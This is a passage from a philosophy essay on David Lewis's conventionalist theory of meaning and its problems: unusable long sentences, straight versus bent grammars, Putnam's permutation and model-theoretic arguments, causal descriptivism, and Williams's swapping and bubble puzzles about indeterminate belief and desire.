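On this account, Ann and Ben must have expectations about each other and preferences about what people do before their sentences mean anything. This is why Lewis wanted to settle Karl's attitudes first, an approach he called "headfirst".

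Jackman (1998), in *Convention and Language*, objects that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", whereas we often say what people think by assuming that they share a language with others. For instance, someone who can't tell elms from beeches may accept a gardener's statement that a tree is an elm. We would then say she believes that the tree is an elm, and we seem to be relying on what "elm" means in English. Lewis could reply, as he did about ordinary belief reports in general, that the report doesn't give the content that explains her behaviour, which may be only that the tree is of the kind the gardener calls "elm". This reply fits the rest of his theory, but it means that the thoughts behind our conventions are often not the ones we would ordinarily report.

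### One language, many grammars

Lewis's conventions govern whole sentences, because nobody can be truthful by uttering just the word "London", which isn't true or false. Schwarz (2006) writes in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* that there is no convention to mean London by "London". (Other philosophers who ground meaning in convention do include words.) Lewis's account of words must therefore come from a grammar, which assigns values to words and has rules for combining them into sentences with truth conditions.

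More than one grammar can generate the same language. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "it's raining" and "it's not raining". The obvious grammar assigns to "raining" the set of situations in which it is raining. "It's raining" is true in the situations in that set, and "it's not raining" is true in the others. A second grammar assigns to "raining" the set of situations in which it is not raining, but counts "it's raining" as true in the situations outside the set and "it's not raining" as true in those inside it. Both grammars give both sentences the right truth conditions, so people who are truthful and trusting in this language will behave the same way whichever grammar we use to describe it. In a richer language, a grammar can change what names and predicates refer to and still give every sentence the right truth conditions.

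Lewis accepted this consequence in 1975. In a passage Williams quotes, Lewis wrote that he knew "no way of making objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. He thought it would be absurd to give up talking about what words mean. But on his view, what they mean depends on which grammar is best, and is no more objective than our ways of evaluating grammars. The second weather grammar is needlessly roundabout, so by our standards "raining" stands for the rainy situations.

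Williams sees an advantage in this, because it explains why simplicity should be a guide to the truth about meaning. Linguists decide what words mean by looking for a simple and systematic grammar. If the meaning of a word just is whatever the best grammar assigns to it, that method needs no further justification. The drawback is that if people had evaluated grammars by very different standards, they could have been right to assign very different meanings to the same words.

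Lewis was also fairly undemanding about what a grammar assigns to a word, as long as the values yielded the right truth conditions. Schwarz points out that even a good grammar might assign "London" the set of all the city's properties rather than the city itself. Some semanticists prefer this because it lets them treat "London" and "every city" in the same way.

### Sentences that nobody will ever use

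English has infinitely many sentences, but only finitely many have fewer than a thousand words, so almost all of them are too long for anyone to use. Stephen Schiffer saw that this was a problem for Lewis. Let *L*₁ be English, and let *L*₂ agree with English about every sentence that anyone might utter but assign absurd truth conditions to the rest. English speakers never utter the other sentences, so they never utter them falsely in *L*₂, and nobody expects them to utter them. They are therefore as truthful and trusting in *L*₂ as in English.

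Lewis first tried to solve this by redefining trust in terms of probability. On the new definition, Ann is trusting in *L* with respect to a sentence *S* to the extent that this ratio is greater than one:

P(someone utters *S* | *S* is true in *L*) / P(someone utters *S* | *S* is false in *L*).

If she thinks there is a 2% chance of hearing "it's raining" in the next hour when it is raining, and a 0.01% chance when it isn't, the ratio is 200. For a sentence of a million words, both probabilities will be tiny, but one could still be larger than the other.

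John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that people give some sentences zero probability of being uttered. The ratio would then be 0/0, which is undefined, and the new definition would not distinguish English from *L*₂ either. In *Meaning Without Use* (1992), Lewis denied that the probabilities are zero. He found it less likely that anyone would utter a given million-word sentence than a given thousand-word one, which would make no sense if both had zero probability.

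But by then he had found a better objection to his own proposal. If you heard someone utter a million-word sentence full of nested clauses and cross-references, you wouldn't take it as a sincere report. You would think the speaker was filibustering, trying to set a record, or mad. Suppose the chance that someone utters the sentence for such a reason is 10⁻³⁰, whether it is true or false, and the chance that someone utters it as an honest report is 10⁻⁴⁰ if it is true and zero if it is false. The ratio of the chance that it is uttered if true to the chance that it is uttered if false is then 1.0000000001, which is very little to base a meaning on. If the sentence is too complicated for anyone to attempt honestly, the ratio is exactly one.

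In *On Meaning Without Use*, Keiser (2021) argues that if this is a problem, it affects every theory that explains meaning by people's actions and mental states. Strict conditions on use exclude the long sentences of English, while lax ones let in languages where "12@#:FHp98+" is a meaningful sentence. She responds by questioning whether a shared language contains unusable sentences. Hawthorne had imagined two people whose languages differ only over sentences too long for either of them to utter. They would have no trouble communicating, which he took to count against Lewis. Keiser concludes instead that they share a language, namely the part on which they agree.

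This is reasonable if we posit languages only to explain communication, but awkward if we also think that adding one more "very" to a sentence can't turn it into nonsense. Keiser replies that anyone who thinks so is assuming that English has a particular grammar, and that on any viable view of what such a grammar is, convention determines what the long sentences mean too. But many grammars give the same results for all the sentences people can use, so the second part of her reply seems to require a reason for preferring one of them.

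### Straight and bent rules

Lewis took it for granted that sentences too long for anyone to use have meanings, and his final answer was that we extrapolate what they mean from the sentences people do use. Use gives those sentences truth conditions, which determine rules of syntax and semantics, and "the rules determine the rest of the meanings". For example, English speakers use sentences with one, two or three occurrences of "very", and the rule that covers these also covers a sentence with ten thousand.

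Lewis had known about this answer all along but had been frightened off it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, as Saul Kripke interpreted him, had argued that any finite stretch of use fits many different rules, and Goodman had raised the same difficulty with grue. Lewis's own example adds one rule to an ordinary grammar of English: any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. Suppose a sentence repeats "Tom ate a cabbage" forty-one times, joined by "and". It is true under the ordinary grammar if Tom ate a cabbage, but under the extended grammar if God is great. The extended grammar also gives that meaning to the word "cabbage" written forty-one times in a row. If nobody ever uses such expressions, the two grammars give the same results for everything people do use.

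By 1992 Lewis thought he shouldn't have been frightened. He called the ordinary grammar "straight" and the cabbage grammar "bent", and held that extrapolating means going on according to straight rules. People have no difficulty telling the two apart, and no linguist would propose the cabbage rule. He admitted he couldn't guarantee that all straight grammars that fit our use agree about the remaining sentences. But he saw no reason to worry, because people use so many and such varied sentences.

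Lewis couldn't define a straight rule as one that we can state briefly in English, because he was using straight rules to explain what English sentences mean. He concluded that the distinction between straight rules and others has to come before any theory of meaning, even if that requires taking the distinction as primitive or accepting universals, and he referred readers to his own work on natural properties. In 1975, by contrast, he had made the choice among grammars depend on our ways of evaluating them.

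Schiffer asked what would happen if speakers' brains turned out to contain a bent grammar. Lewis thought that the straight one would still give the right meanings, since otherwise we'd be speculating about the secret workings of the brain whenever we extrapolated. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky would probably say that speculating about this is their job. If everyone's brain really did contain the cabbage rule, it isn't obvious to me-

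 or, presumably, to them- that the straight grammar would still be the right one.

Naturalness plays only a small role in this reply. Schwarz stresses that convention directly settles the truth conditions of nearly every sentence anyone might utter, so the straightness of rules matters almost exclusively for sentences nobody uses. The exceptions come from a footnote in which Lewis lets the extrapolated rules correct the evidence of use. Some sentences have truth conditions that everyone already knows to hold, or that nobody could ever check, so no pattern of truthfulness and trust could reveal what they mean.

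The rules can also decide between two languages that fit use almost equally well. Lewis imagines a community of devout theists with a sentence that could mean either that Max likes cookies or that God knows that Max likes cookies. The theists think that each of these is true exactly when the other is, so they are truthful and trusting in both languages. But the sentence contains words for Max, liking and cookies, and none for God or knowing, which favours the simpler reading.

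It is less clear whether the rules that have to be straight include those that assign values to single words. In a discussion under his post *Reference Magnetism*, Schwarz takes Lewis to be talking only about rules for combining words. A commenter argues that the rules must make up a whole grammar, which assigns values to words as well. The cookie example gives the commenter some support, since Lewis relies on what its individual words mean. But Lewis doesn't suggest that "cookies" stands for cookies because they are a more natural class than some rival.

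## Why does the use of sentences leave reference open?

Even if conventions give every English sentence the right truth condition, an interpreter could assign wildly wrong referents to the words without changing any of those truth conditions. The two weather grammars did something like this for the word "raining", but one of them needed a roundabout rule for combining words. The permutation argument shows that an interpreter can reassign the referents of a whole vocabulary at once and keep the ordinary rules for combining words. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the argument famous, though Field, Davidson and others had given versions of it in the 1970s.

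### Moving everyone one place along

Imagine a domain that contains only Ann, Bob and Cy, and a language with a name for each of them, the predicate "tall", and logical words such as "and", "not" and "someone". Ann and Bob are tall and Cy isn't. Now move each name's referent one place along, from Ann to Bob, from Bob to Cy and from Cy back to Ann, and move the things "tall" applies to in the same way:

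| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" | Bob | Cy |
| "Cy" | Cy | Ann |
| "tall" | Ann and Bob | Bob and Cy |

On the shifted interpretation, "Ann is tall" is true because "tall" applies to Bob. "Bob is tall" is true because "tall" applies to Cy. "Cy is tall" is false because "tall" doesn't apply to Ann. All three sentences have the same truth values as before.

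More complex sentences keep their truth values too. Whether "Ann is tall and Cy is not tall" is true depends only on the truth values of its parts, which haven't changed. "Someone is tall" is still true, since "tall" still applies to someone, and "everyone is tall" is still false, since there is still one person "tall" doesn't apply to. The same holds for sentences about relations. If Ann admires only Cy and nobody else in the domain admires anyone, the shifted "admires" relates only Bob to Ann. "Ann admires Cy" is still true, because its two names now refer to Bob and Ann.

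The proof for simple sentences in Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, covers any domain. Let φ be a permutation, a function that sends each thing in the domain to a thing in the domain, never sends two things to the same place, and leaves no place empty. If a name *N* ordinarily refers to *a*, let it refer to φ(*a*). If a predicate *P* ordinarily applies to the members of a set *E*, let it apply to the members of φ[*E*], the set of things to which φ sends them. Then:

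"*N* is *P*" is true on the shifted interpretation
if and only if φ(*a*) is in φ[*E*]
if and only if *a* is in *E*
if and only if "*N* is *P*" is true on the ordinary interpretation.

The second step holds because φ never maps two things to the same thing, so φ(*a*) is in φ[*E*] only if *a* is in *E*. A domain of three things has six permutations, including the one that maps everything to itself, and a domain of ten has 3,628,800.

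The permutation can swap just two things and leave everything else fixed. In Williams's example, it swaps a person called Billy with the Taj Mahal. "Billy" then refers to the Taj Mahal. If Billy is running, "runs" applies to the Taj Mahal and to all the other runners, and "Billy runs" is still true.

### From truth values to truth conditions

A natural objection is that the shifted interpretation gets truth conditions wrong even if it gets truth values right. "Ann is tall" now seems to be about Bob, and Bob could have been tall without Ann being tall. The objection would succeed if "tall" applied to Bob and Cy in every possible world. But an interpreter can shift the predicate separately in each world. In any world, let "tall" apply to Bob if and only if Ann is tall there, to Cy if and only if Bob is tall there, and to Ann if and only if Cy is tall there. Four worlds are enough to show the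 pattern:

| Who is tall in the world | What the shifted "tall" applies to there | "Ann is tall" on either interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Bob and Cy | true |
| Only Cy | Only Ann | false |
| Ann and Cy | Ann and Bob | true |
| No one | Nothing | false |

On the shifted interpretation, "Ann is tall" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where Ann is tall, even though "Ann" refers to Bob. On Lewis's coarse-grained conception of propositions, the sentence expresses the same proposition on the shifted interpretation as on the ordinary one. People who utter it only when they believe that Ann is tall are equally truthful on both, so the two interpretations fit the conventions equally well.

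Sentences about what could have happened don't do much to settle reference. "Cy could have been tall" is true if "Cy is tall" is true in some possible world, and both interpretations agree about that. "Someone who isn't tall could have been" is trickier because its truth depends on what the same person is like in different worlds, but it keeps its truth value as long as the interpreter uses the same permutation in every world. Possible worlds differ in who exists in them, though, so one permutation might not work for them all. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that the argument has difficulty with sentences like this, and Williams replies that the right treatment of variables in the semantic theory overcomes the difficulty.

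If fit alone made an interpretation best, there would be no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. Davidson accepted this indeterminacy. Williams finds it intolerable, and thinks the most persuasive reason to reject it is that it would damage deductive inference.

Lewis rejected it too, although he accepted indeterminacy on a smaller scale. Newton's word "mass", for instance, may refer equally well to two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes. These quantities have much more in common than London and Sydney do.

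### Global descriptivism

The permutation argument doesn't change the truth conditions of sentences. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis considered a theory on which even these are undetermined. The theory extends a modest idea about how new words get their referents. A detective investigating some murders supposes that one man committed them and calls him "Jack the Ripper". The detective's other words already have referents, and the new name refers to whoever comes closest to fitting the detective's description. Several names can also get their referents together. If the detective thinks that a couple committed the murders, "Jack" and "Jill" can both get referents from a theory about what each of them did and how they are related.

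Lewis thought this local descriptivism was a large part of the truth about reference, if stated carefully. A careful statement allows the description to be slightly wrong, for example, and to mention the speaker. But local descriptivism explains how new words get their referents only if old words already have theirs. Global descriptivism extends the method to the entire vocabulary, so that there are no old words left to explain. It says that our words refer to whatever makes our total theory of the world true. Lewis didn't specify what belongs to total theory. Williams suggests that it consists of all the platitudes, from every area of life, that people consider too obvious to question.

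Suppose the three people's neighbours hold the total theory that Cy is tall and Ann and Bob aren't. The neighbours seem to be wrong about everyone, but their theory is true on an interpretation where "tall" applies only to Cy and the names refer as usual. According to global descriptivism, that is therefore what they mean, and they haven't made a mistake. They could be wrong only by contradicting themselves or by believing in more things than there are. A theory on which there are four people, for example, can't be true in a domain of three.

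This result is worse than the permutation argument's, because global descriptivism makes the neighbours' mistaken claims true, while a permutation keeps false sentences false. Schwarz stresses in *Lewis on magnetism* that Putnam's paradox is about whether our total theory could be false, and so about the truth values of sentences rather than the reference of words.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

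Putnam's target was metaphysical realism, by which he meant the view that even an ideal theory might be false. For example, a metaphysical realist thinks that we could all be brains in a vat whose experiences are systematically misleading, and that no evidence would show it. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) asks us to imagine a theory that is consistent, simple and beautiful and predicts every observation correctly. He assumes that the world has infinitely many parts and that the theory is right about this.

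A model of a theory is a domain of things, together with an assignment of referents from that domain, on which all the theory's sentences are true. The ideal theory is consistent, so it has models, including one of every infinite size. We can choose one with exactly as many things as the world has parts, and pair each thing in the model with a part of the world. We then carry the assignment over to the world, so that a predicate applies to the parts of the world paired with the things it applies to in the model. The ideal theory is true of the world on this interpretation. A realist who still thinks the theory might be false has to explain why this isn't the interpretation we intend, and Putnam argues that nothing about our evidence or our theoretical standards rules it out.

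Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argues that observation doesn't settle what words refer to. He supposes that words like "red" and "touches" already apply correctly to everything people can observe. He then takes any model of the ideal theory and replaces the things that stand in for observable objects with the objects themselves. The resulting model agrees with every observation, but it may be wildly wrong about what is too small to see, such as which molecules touch. Putnam then repeats the argument with sense data as the only observable things, which leaves the reference of "cat" and "dog" open as well.

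Lewis points out that hardly any of this requires advanced logic. In one standard sense, a consistent theory is a theory that has a model. Copying a model onto other things fairly obviously keeps its sentences true, and requires only that there be enough of them to copy it onto. So almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, except when the world is too small or the theory is inconsistent. Lewis mentions that the mathematician Max Newman made essentially this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

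Real model theory adds two refinements. The completeness theorem implies that a theory has a model if no one could derive a contradiction from it, so we can define consistency by what people can prove. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that any infinite world, whatever its size, is big enough for the theory. Lewis thought neither mattered much, because it would already be incredible if an ideal theory could be wrong about the world only by getting its size wrong. He also complained that Putnam had no right to treat words like "and" and "every" as already meaningful when all the other words still needed an interpretation.

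The quality of the theory doesn't matter to the argument either, since any consistent theory, even one that someone simply made up, would be true on some interpretation. Lewis guessed that Putnam had in mind a version of global descriptivism on which our words already refer to whatever would make the ideal theory true, even if we never arrive at that theory. On this version, our present theory could still be wrong.

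### Van Fraassen's complication

The argument needs more than a consistent theory and a large enough world, because some words may already have their meanings. Bas van Fraassen (1997) imagines a language whose only non-logical word is "water". One theory in this language implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. It is consistent and has only infinite models. But suppose there are finitely many water molecules and every sample of water is a collection of them. Then there are only finitely many samples of water, so the theory is false on any interpretation where "water" refers to water.

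To get around the example, Putnam has to assume that nothing has fixed what "water" refers to. Suppose the theory must agree only with the observation sentences in which people have actually classified something as water or not. There are finitely many of these, so in an infinite world they leave infinitely many things that an interpreter can count as either. The argument then works again, but it depends on the assumption about what fixes reference. On this point van Fraassen's example supports Lewis's diagnosis.

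Van Fraassen himself had a different solution. He thinks the paradox arises when we treat our own language as if it were an unknown language that we had to decode from recordings. We can specify Putnam's deviant interpretation only if we can describe the parts of the world, and if we can describe them, we can also say that an interpretation is wrong unless it assigns cats to "cat". He calls "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology. It could have been false, since English speakers might have used "cat" for gnats, but no one who uses the word can coherently deny it.

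Van Fraassen seems right that a theory in our own language doesn't become true merely because it's true on some interpretation. But if "cat" could have denoted gnats, we can still ask why it doesn't, and he agrees that there are empirical questions about how people came to use words as they do. An interpretationist must answer that "cat" denotes cats because the best interpretation assigns cats to it. Until she explains what makes that interpretation better than its rivals, she can't dismiss them on the grounds that "'cat' denotes cats" is undeniable.

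### Just more theory

Most philosophers first object that the deviant interpretations ignore causation. Ann, not Bob, is the source of people's use of the name "Ann". Perhaps a name has to refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. Putnam rejected this suggestion in 1977, arguing that how "causes" gets its referent is as puzzling as how "cat" does. In *Models and Reality* he wrote that adding a causal theory of reference to science is "just adding more theory", and that an interpreter can make the enlarged theory true as easily as the old one.

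Suppose we add "refers", "causes" and quotation names for its words to the three people's language. Ordinarily, "causes" relates Ann to the use of "Ann", Bob to the use of "Bob", and Cy to the use of "Cy". If we shift the people one place along as before but leave the words where they are, "causes" relates Bob to the use of "Ann", and "refers" relates "Ann" to Bob. The sentence "'Ann' refers to the person who causes the use of 'Ann'" is true on this shifted interpretation, because Bob is the person who stands in both shifted relations to the name. Every other sentence of the causal theory is also true. Adding sentences about causation therefore does not rule out the shifted interpretation, and Putnam was right about that much.

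Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the causal constraint itself, rather than make the causal theory true. Bob doesn't cause people to use the name "Ann", however someone interprets the word "causes", so an interpretation on which "Ann" refers to Bob violates the constraint. Lewis credited the philosopher Michael Devitt and others with making this reply earlier.

The distinction is familiar outside philosophy. If the law requires drivers to be over seventeen, a twelve-year-old can't comply by finding an interpretation of "over seventeen" that applies to twelve-year-olds. The legislators need meaningful words to state their requirement, but whether the child meets it depends on his age.

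Lewis thought people might still side with Putnam for two reasons. One concerns the rules of debate. Whenever a realist describes a constraint on reference, her opponent can ask what gives the words of her description their referents. If she repeats her answer, she seems to beg the question, and if she gives a new one, she faces the same challenge again. She can't win on these terms, but she may still have described the right constraint, in words that refer to what they do because of that constraint.

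Lewis took the other reason more seriously. People could have used any word for anything, which suggests that if a causal theory of reference is true, it is true because we decided that our words should work that way. The constraint would then be one more thing we say or think, and an interpreter could reinterpret it along with everything else. Putnam seems to have held something like this view, since he wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does." Lewis thought the main lesson of the paradox was that this view fails. He held that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how that is to be settled.

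Putnam also allowed that the argument doesn't affect Platonists who claim that the mind grasps its objects directly by some non-natural power. Lewis couldn't see why they should be exempt. If holding a cat in your hands doesn't help you refer to it, it is hard to see why grasping it with a supernatural mental power would. And if Platonists may say that the grasp itself, rather than a theory about it, fixes reference, then causal theorists may say the same about causation.

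Most metaphysical realists think that Putnam's move begs the question, and Lewis's distinction explains why. But the distinction shows only that a further constraint could help, without identifying one. Lewis inferred that there must be one because he was certain that Putnam's conclusion is false. A sceptic can also ask why reference should conform to causation rather than to the shifted relation, which the shifted interpretation fits perfectly. Lewis can't answer that speakers chose causation, because he has denied that their choices settle this. He would have to say that reference, or the best interpretation, by its nature involves causation and not the shifted relation.

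PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam never accepted that reference is radically indeterminate. He thought the argument reduced metaphysical realism to absurdity, and he preferred to explain understanding by people's ability to verify sentences. Button (2013) argues against the realist differently in *The Limits of Realism*. He argues that anyone who worries that appearances might be radically deceptive must also worry that all her thoughts lack content, and that this second worry is incoherent. A review of *The Limits of Realism* describes this as a change from "Cartesian angst" to "Kantian angst". Button's argument challenges a realist who doubts nearly everything else but assumes that her words refer. It is less of a challenge to Lewis's reply, since someone can distinguish conforming to a constraint from describing it without taking radical deception seriously.

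### Causes and descriptions

A causal constraint on names would rule out the shifted interpretation of the three-person language, but only because everyone in the domain has a name. If "Ann", "Bob" and "Cy" must refer to Ann, Bob and Cy, then "tall" has to apply to Ann and Bob for the sentences to keep their truth values. Most pebbles have no names, so a permutation could leave every named thing alone and swap a red pebble on one beach with a grey pebble on another. "Red" would then apply to the grey pebble and not to the red one, and every sentence would still keep its truth value. A causal theorist therefore needs a constraint on predicates too.

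Lewis doubted that anyone had a causal theory of reference that covered the whole language. In 1984 there was a fairly well-developed causal theory for the names of people and places, and a sketchy one for chemical substances and biological species. He saw no sign of one for a word like "in". Even the promising cases are complicated because, as Putnam points out, textbooks may be the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons, though "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks.

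Lewis preferred to include the causal links in the descriptions that speakers associate with their words, a view he called causal descriptivism. Someone who can't tell beeches from elms may still think of beeches as the trees that are the source, in a certain way, of her use of the word "beech", and of elms as the source of her use of "elm". These descriptions pick out different trees even if she can't say anything else to distinguish them. The word still refers through a causal connection, but only because that connection is part of what she believes about its referent.

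Lewis had several reasons for preferring causal descriptivism to a pure causal theory. Causal theories work less often than many philosophers assume, and sometimes an ordinary description does better. In some puzzling cases, causes and descriptions seem to point to different referents. A speaker can weigh causal and non-causal descriptions in a single cluster, and the word refers to whatever fits the cluster best. Where a pure causal theory gives the right result, causal descriptivism can give the same one. Lewis noted that even Saul Kripke, who did much to popularise causal theories, grudgingly admitted this, though Kripke doubted that anyone could state either kind of theory without circularity.

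Causal descriptivism really is just more theory. The description of beeches contains the word "source", and an interpreter who is free to reinterpret "source" can make the description fit cabbages. Causal descriptivism can explain how "beech" refers once other words do, but it can't supply the constraint that global descriptivism lacks. Lewis therefore looked for that constraint in the referents themselves, and proposed that some things and classes are more eligible to be referred to than others. He would have preferred to start with thought and then move on to language, but he expected the same problem to arise for thought.

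## Why do behaviour and evidence leave belief and desire open?

An interpreter who is wrong about a person's beliefs can often still explain her behaviour by also being wrong about her desires. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup in a restaurant. She probably wants mushroom soup and believes that ordering it will get her some. But she would have just as good a reason to order it if she wanted a saucer of mud and believed that waiters bring mud to people who ask for mushroom soup. Schwarz uses this case, which borrows Lewis's favourite example of a senseless desire, to show that decision theory alone doesn't settle what Mary believes and wants.

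Mary's evidence counts against the mud interpretation. According to folk psychology, people constantly form beliefs about their surroundings through perception, and most of these beliefs are true. So when the waiter puts a bowl of soup in front of Mary, she should believe that it's soup. If she wanted mud, she should be disappointed and try ordering something else next time. If she happily finishes the bowl and orders the same thing the next day, the mud interpretation no longer makes sense of what she does.

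The interpretation on which Mary wants mud would fit badly even if the kitchen closed before anyone served her, because Lewis's principle of fit also covers what she would do if she had evidence that she never receives. She might have seen the waiter carrying soup to another table, or noticed a bucket of mud by the door with a sign inviting customers to help themselves. If she would still have ordered soup and ignored the bucket, she presumably doesn't want mud.

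An interpreter could still defend the claim that Mary wants mud by adding that she only wants mud that looks, smells and tastes exactly like soup, and that she believes the restaurant serves it. Then nothing she sees or tastes will disappoint her, because she can't detect the difference between such mud and soup. Lewis saw that an interpreter could reinterpret all of a person's beliefs and desires in the same way.

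### Swapping worlds

In an example from Schwarz, Mary wants a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved, and she believes she has just received one. She says she wants an ordinary mushroom soup, but perhaps she thinks "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

Lewis gave a general method for constructing such interpretations. In his simplified model, an interpretation assigns every possible world a probability and a value. He called two worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. An ordinary world where Mary eats soup is equivalent to one where the soup becomes a kangaroo whenever she looks away and always changes back before she can see it. A world where she sees it change, or finds paw prints on the tablecloth, is not equivalent, because her evidence is different.

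The method is to take two equivalent worlds and swap their probabilities and values. Lewis gave no numbers, but a case with three worlds is enough to show what happens:

| World | Original probability and value | Probability and value after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mary orders, and the soup stays soup | 0.45, value 10 | 0.05, value 0 |
| Mary orders, and the unobserved soup becomes a kangaroo | 0.05, value 0 | 0.45, value 10 |
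| Mary doesn't order | 0.50, value 4 | 0.50, value 4 |

On the original interpretation, the expected value of ordering is

(0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 9,

which is better than the 4 she gets from not ordering. After the swap, the expected value is

(0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 9.

Mary has exactly as much reason to order as before. But she now thinks that if she orders, there is a 90% chance that the soup will turn into a kangaroo, and that is the outcome she wants.

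No further evidence would separate the two interpretations. Anything Mary could learn is true in both of the worlds where she orders or false in both, so learning it either rules out both worlds or leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. More generally, let *K* be a class of equivalent worlds, and let *V*(*K*) be the average value of the worlds in *K*, weighted by how probable each is given *K*. The value of an action *B* after evidence *E* is then

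*V*ₑ(*B*) = Σ *C*(*K* | *E* and *B*) × *V*(*K*),

where the sum runs over classes rather than single worlds. A swap within a class changes neither the probability of the class nor its average value, so it changes nothing on the right-hand side. Fit depends only on these two quantities, and an interpreter can distribute them among the worlds in a class in any way that preserves them.

Lewis noted that any decent world is equivalent to worlds where induction fails horribly and to worlds where everything the subject doesn't observe is horribly nasty. Suppose Mary gives money to a charity that digs wells in a country she'll never visit. A world where the wells provide clean water is equivalent to one where they poison the villagers and the charity sends her cheerful forged reports. An interpreter who swaps these two worlds will describe Mary as trying to poison people and confident that she's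 succeeding.

This is much worse than the indeterminacy about whether Karla thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen, because swapping can reverse a person's view of the world. Swapping works even if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for her.

The representation theorems that yield a unique probability function, and so might seem to rule out swapping, assume a very wide range of preferences, such as one between ordinary soup and kangaroo soup. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, points out that people's choices give the interpreter less to work with, because people can act only on what is near them. Nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over. Williams considers the reply that God might offer someone this choice. He answers that she would have to signal her choice to God, so she would directly choose only to give the signal.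 An interpreter could then ask what she believed the signal would bring about, which raises the same problem.

### Does a more realistic model help?

Lewis conjectured that a more realistic model would still let an interpreter turn reasonable interpretations into perverse ones, but he didn't prove it.

In some cases it's fairly easy to see why he might be right. If folk psychology requires people to be only roughly rational, more interpretations will pass the test of fit. The model also ignores self-ascription, but including it may even help the perverse interpreter. Everyone of Mary's kind gets their attitudes from a single scheme, so the scheme must also fit a man at the next table who might be watching the soup while Mary looks away. But an interpreter can assign to a certain brain state the content that soup turns into a kangaroo when *I* can't detect it, which fits Mary and the man equally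 well.

Williams examines two other simplifications in detail. One is Lewis's assumption that people become certain of their evidence. In a badly lit restaurant, Mary might become only 80% confident that the bowl contains soup and 20% confident that it contains porridge. Jeffrey's rule for such cases sets each of her new probabilities to a weighted average, 0.8 times what it would be if she were certain of soup plus 0.2 times what it would be if she were certain of porridge. Swapping makes no difference to fit if she is certain either way, so it makes no difference under the weighted average.

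The argument would fail if experience could act directly on Mary's confidence that unobserved soup turns into kangaroos. For example, a friend might tell her that it does, and hearing this might by itself set her confidence at 0.0001. Her evidence would then bear directly on a difference between the ordinary world and the kangaroo world. Williams thinks this objection would be hard to defend, because it requires a particular theory of which propositions experience acts on directly and what probabilities it gives them, and philosophers have done little to develop such theories.

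The other, more serious simplification is that Lewis's model uses evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by how good things are likely to be given that the person performs it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is likely to bring about. In the version Williams considers, a person divides her confidence among hypotheses about the background conditions that her action can't affect, then averages how good the action would be on each hypothesis.

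How soup behaves when unobserved is a background condition of this kind. To apply causal decision theory, we need to divide the world where Mary doesn't order into two:

| | Soup stays soup | Unobserved soup becomes a kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| **Mary orders** | 0.45, value 10 | 0.05, value 0 |
| **Mary doesn't order** | 0.45, value 4 | 0.05, value 4 |

Mary is 90% confident that soup stays soup, so ordering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, as before. If we swap the two entries in the top row, the probability that soup stays soup becomes 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, and ordering is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. She would still order, because not ordering is worth only 4. But if not ordering had been worth 6, she would have had reason to order on the original interpretation and reason not to on the new one. The swap can therefore change which actions make sense, and Lewis's argument fails by the standards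 of his own decision theory.

Williams repairs it by swapping whole background hypotheses. If the interpreter also swaps the two entries in the bottom row, Mary is 90% confident that unobserved soup becomes a kangaroo, and ordering is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 again. The repair works as long as both hypotheses are compatible with everything Mary might observe and do, and Lewis chose his perverse worlds to meet that condition. So causal decision theory leaves the interpreter less freedom, but Mary's beliefs and desires are still left open.

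### Bubbles

Williams also develops the argument into what he calls the bubble puzzle. Karl sees some banknotes in a box on the far end of a seesaw, hits the near end, and catches the money as it flies up. We would normally say that he wants to be rich and thinks that hitting the seesaw will make him rich. But perhaps he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that. This belief and desire would give him an equally good reason to hit the seesaw.

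Karl's bubble, in Williams's sense, is a part of the world big enough to determine what evidence he gets and what he does. Every ordinary world has a twin that contains an exact copy of the bubble, surrounded by void. Karl has the same evidence and acts the same way in both, so an interpreter can give each twin the probability and value that its ordinary world had. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the resulting interpretation as one on which Karl has very little confidence in anything that happens outside his immediate surroundings, and is indifferent to it.

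Swapping is only one way to produce perverse interpretations. Under evidential decision theory, an interpreter could move all of a class's probability to a single world and give that world the class's average value. In Mary's case, the kangaroo world would then have probability 0.5 and value 9. Or the interpreter could give each of the two worlds where she orders a probability of 0.25 and a value of 9, so that she would consider them equally likely and equally good. Williams adds that the interpreter could leave probabilities and values undefined for anything smaller than a class. Karl would then have no attitudes about whether anything exists outside the bubble.

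If all these interpretations were equally correct, there would be no fact about whether people ever think about distant stars, or only about surroundings in which everything looks as if there were stars. This goes further than ordinary scepticism, since an ordinary sceptic doubts whether Karl knows that there are stars but assumes that he has a belief about stars which could be false. Unlike the permutation argument, which changed the referents of words but kept the truth conditions of sentences the same, the bubble puzzle changes the truth conditions of beliefs. It also applies to thought directly, without assuming that people think in sentences.

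The indeterminacy would also spread to language. On Lewis's account, "I'd like a mushroom soup" gets its truth condition from what people expect of those who say it. Schwarz notes that if it's indeterminate whether people expect the speaker to want ordinary soup or the kangaroo kind, the sentence's meaning may be indeterminate too.

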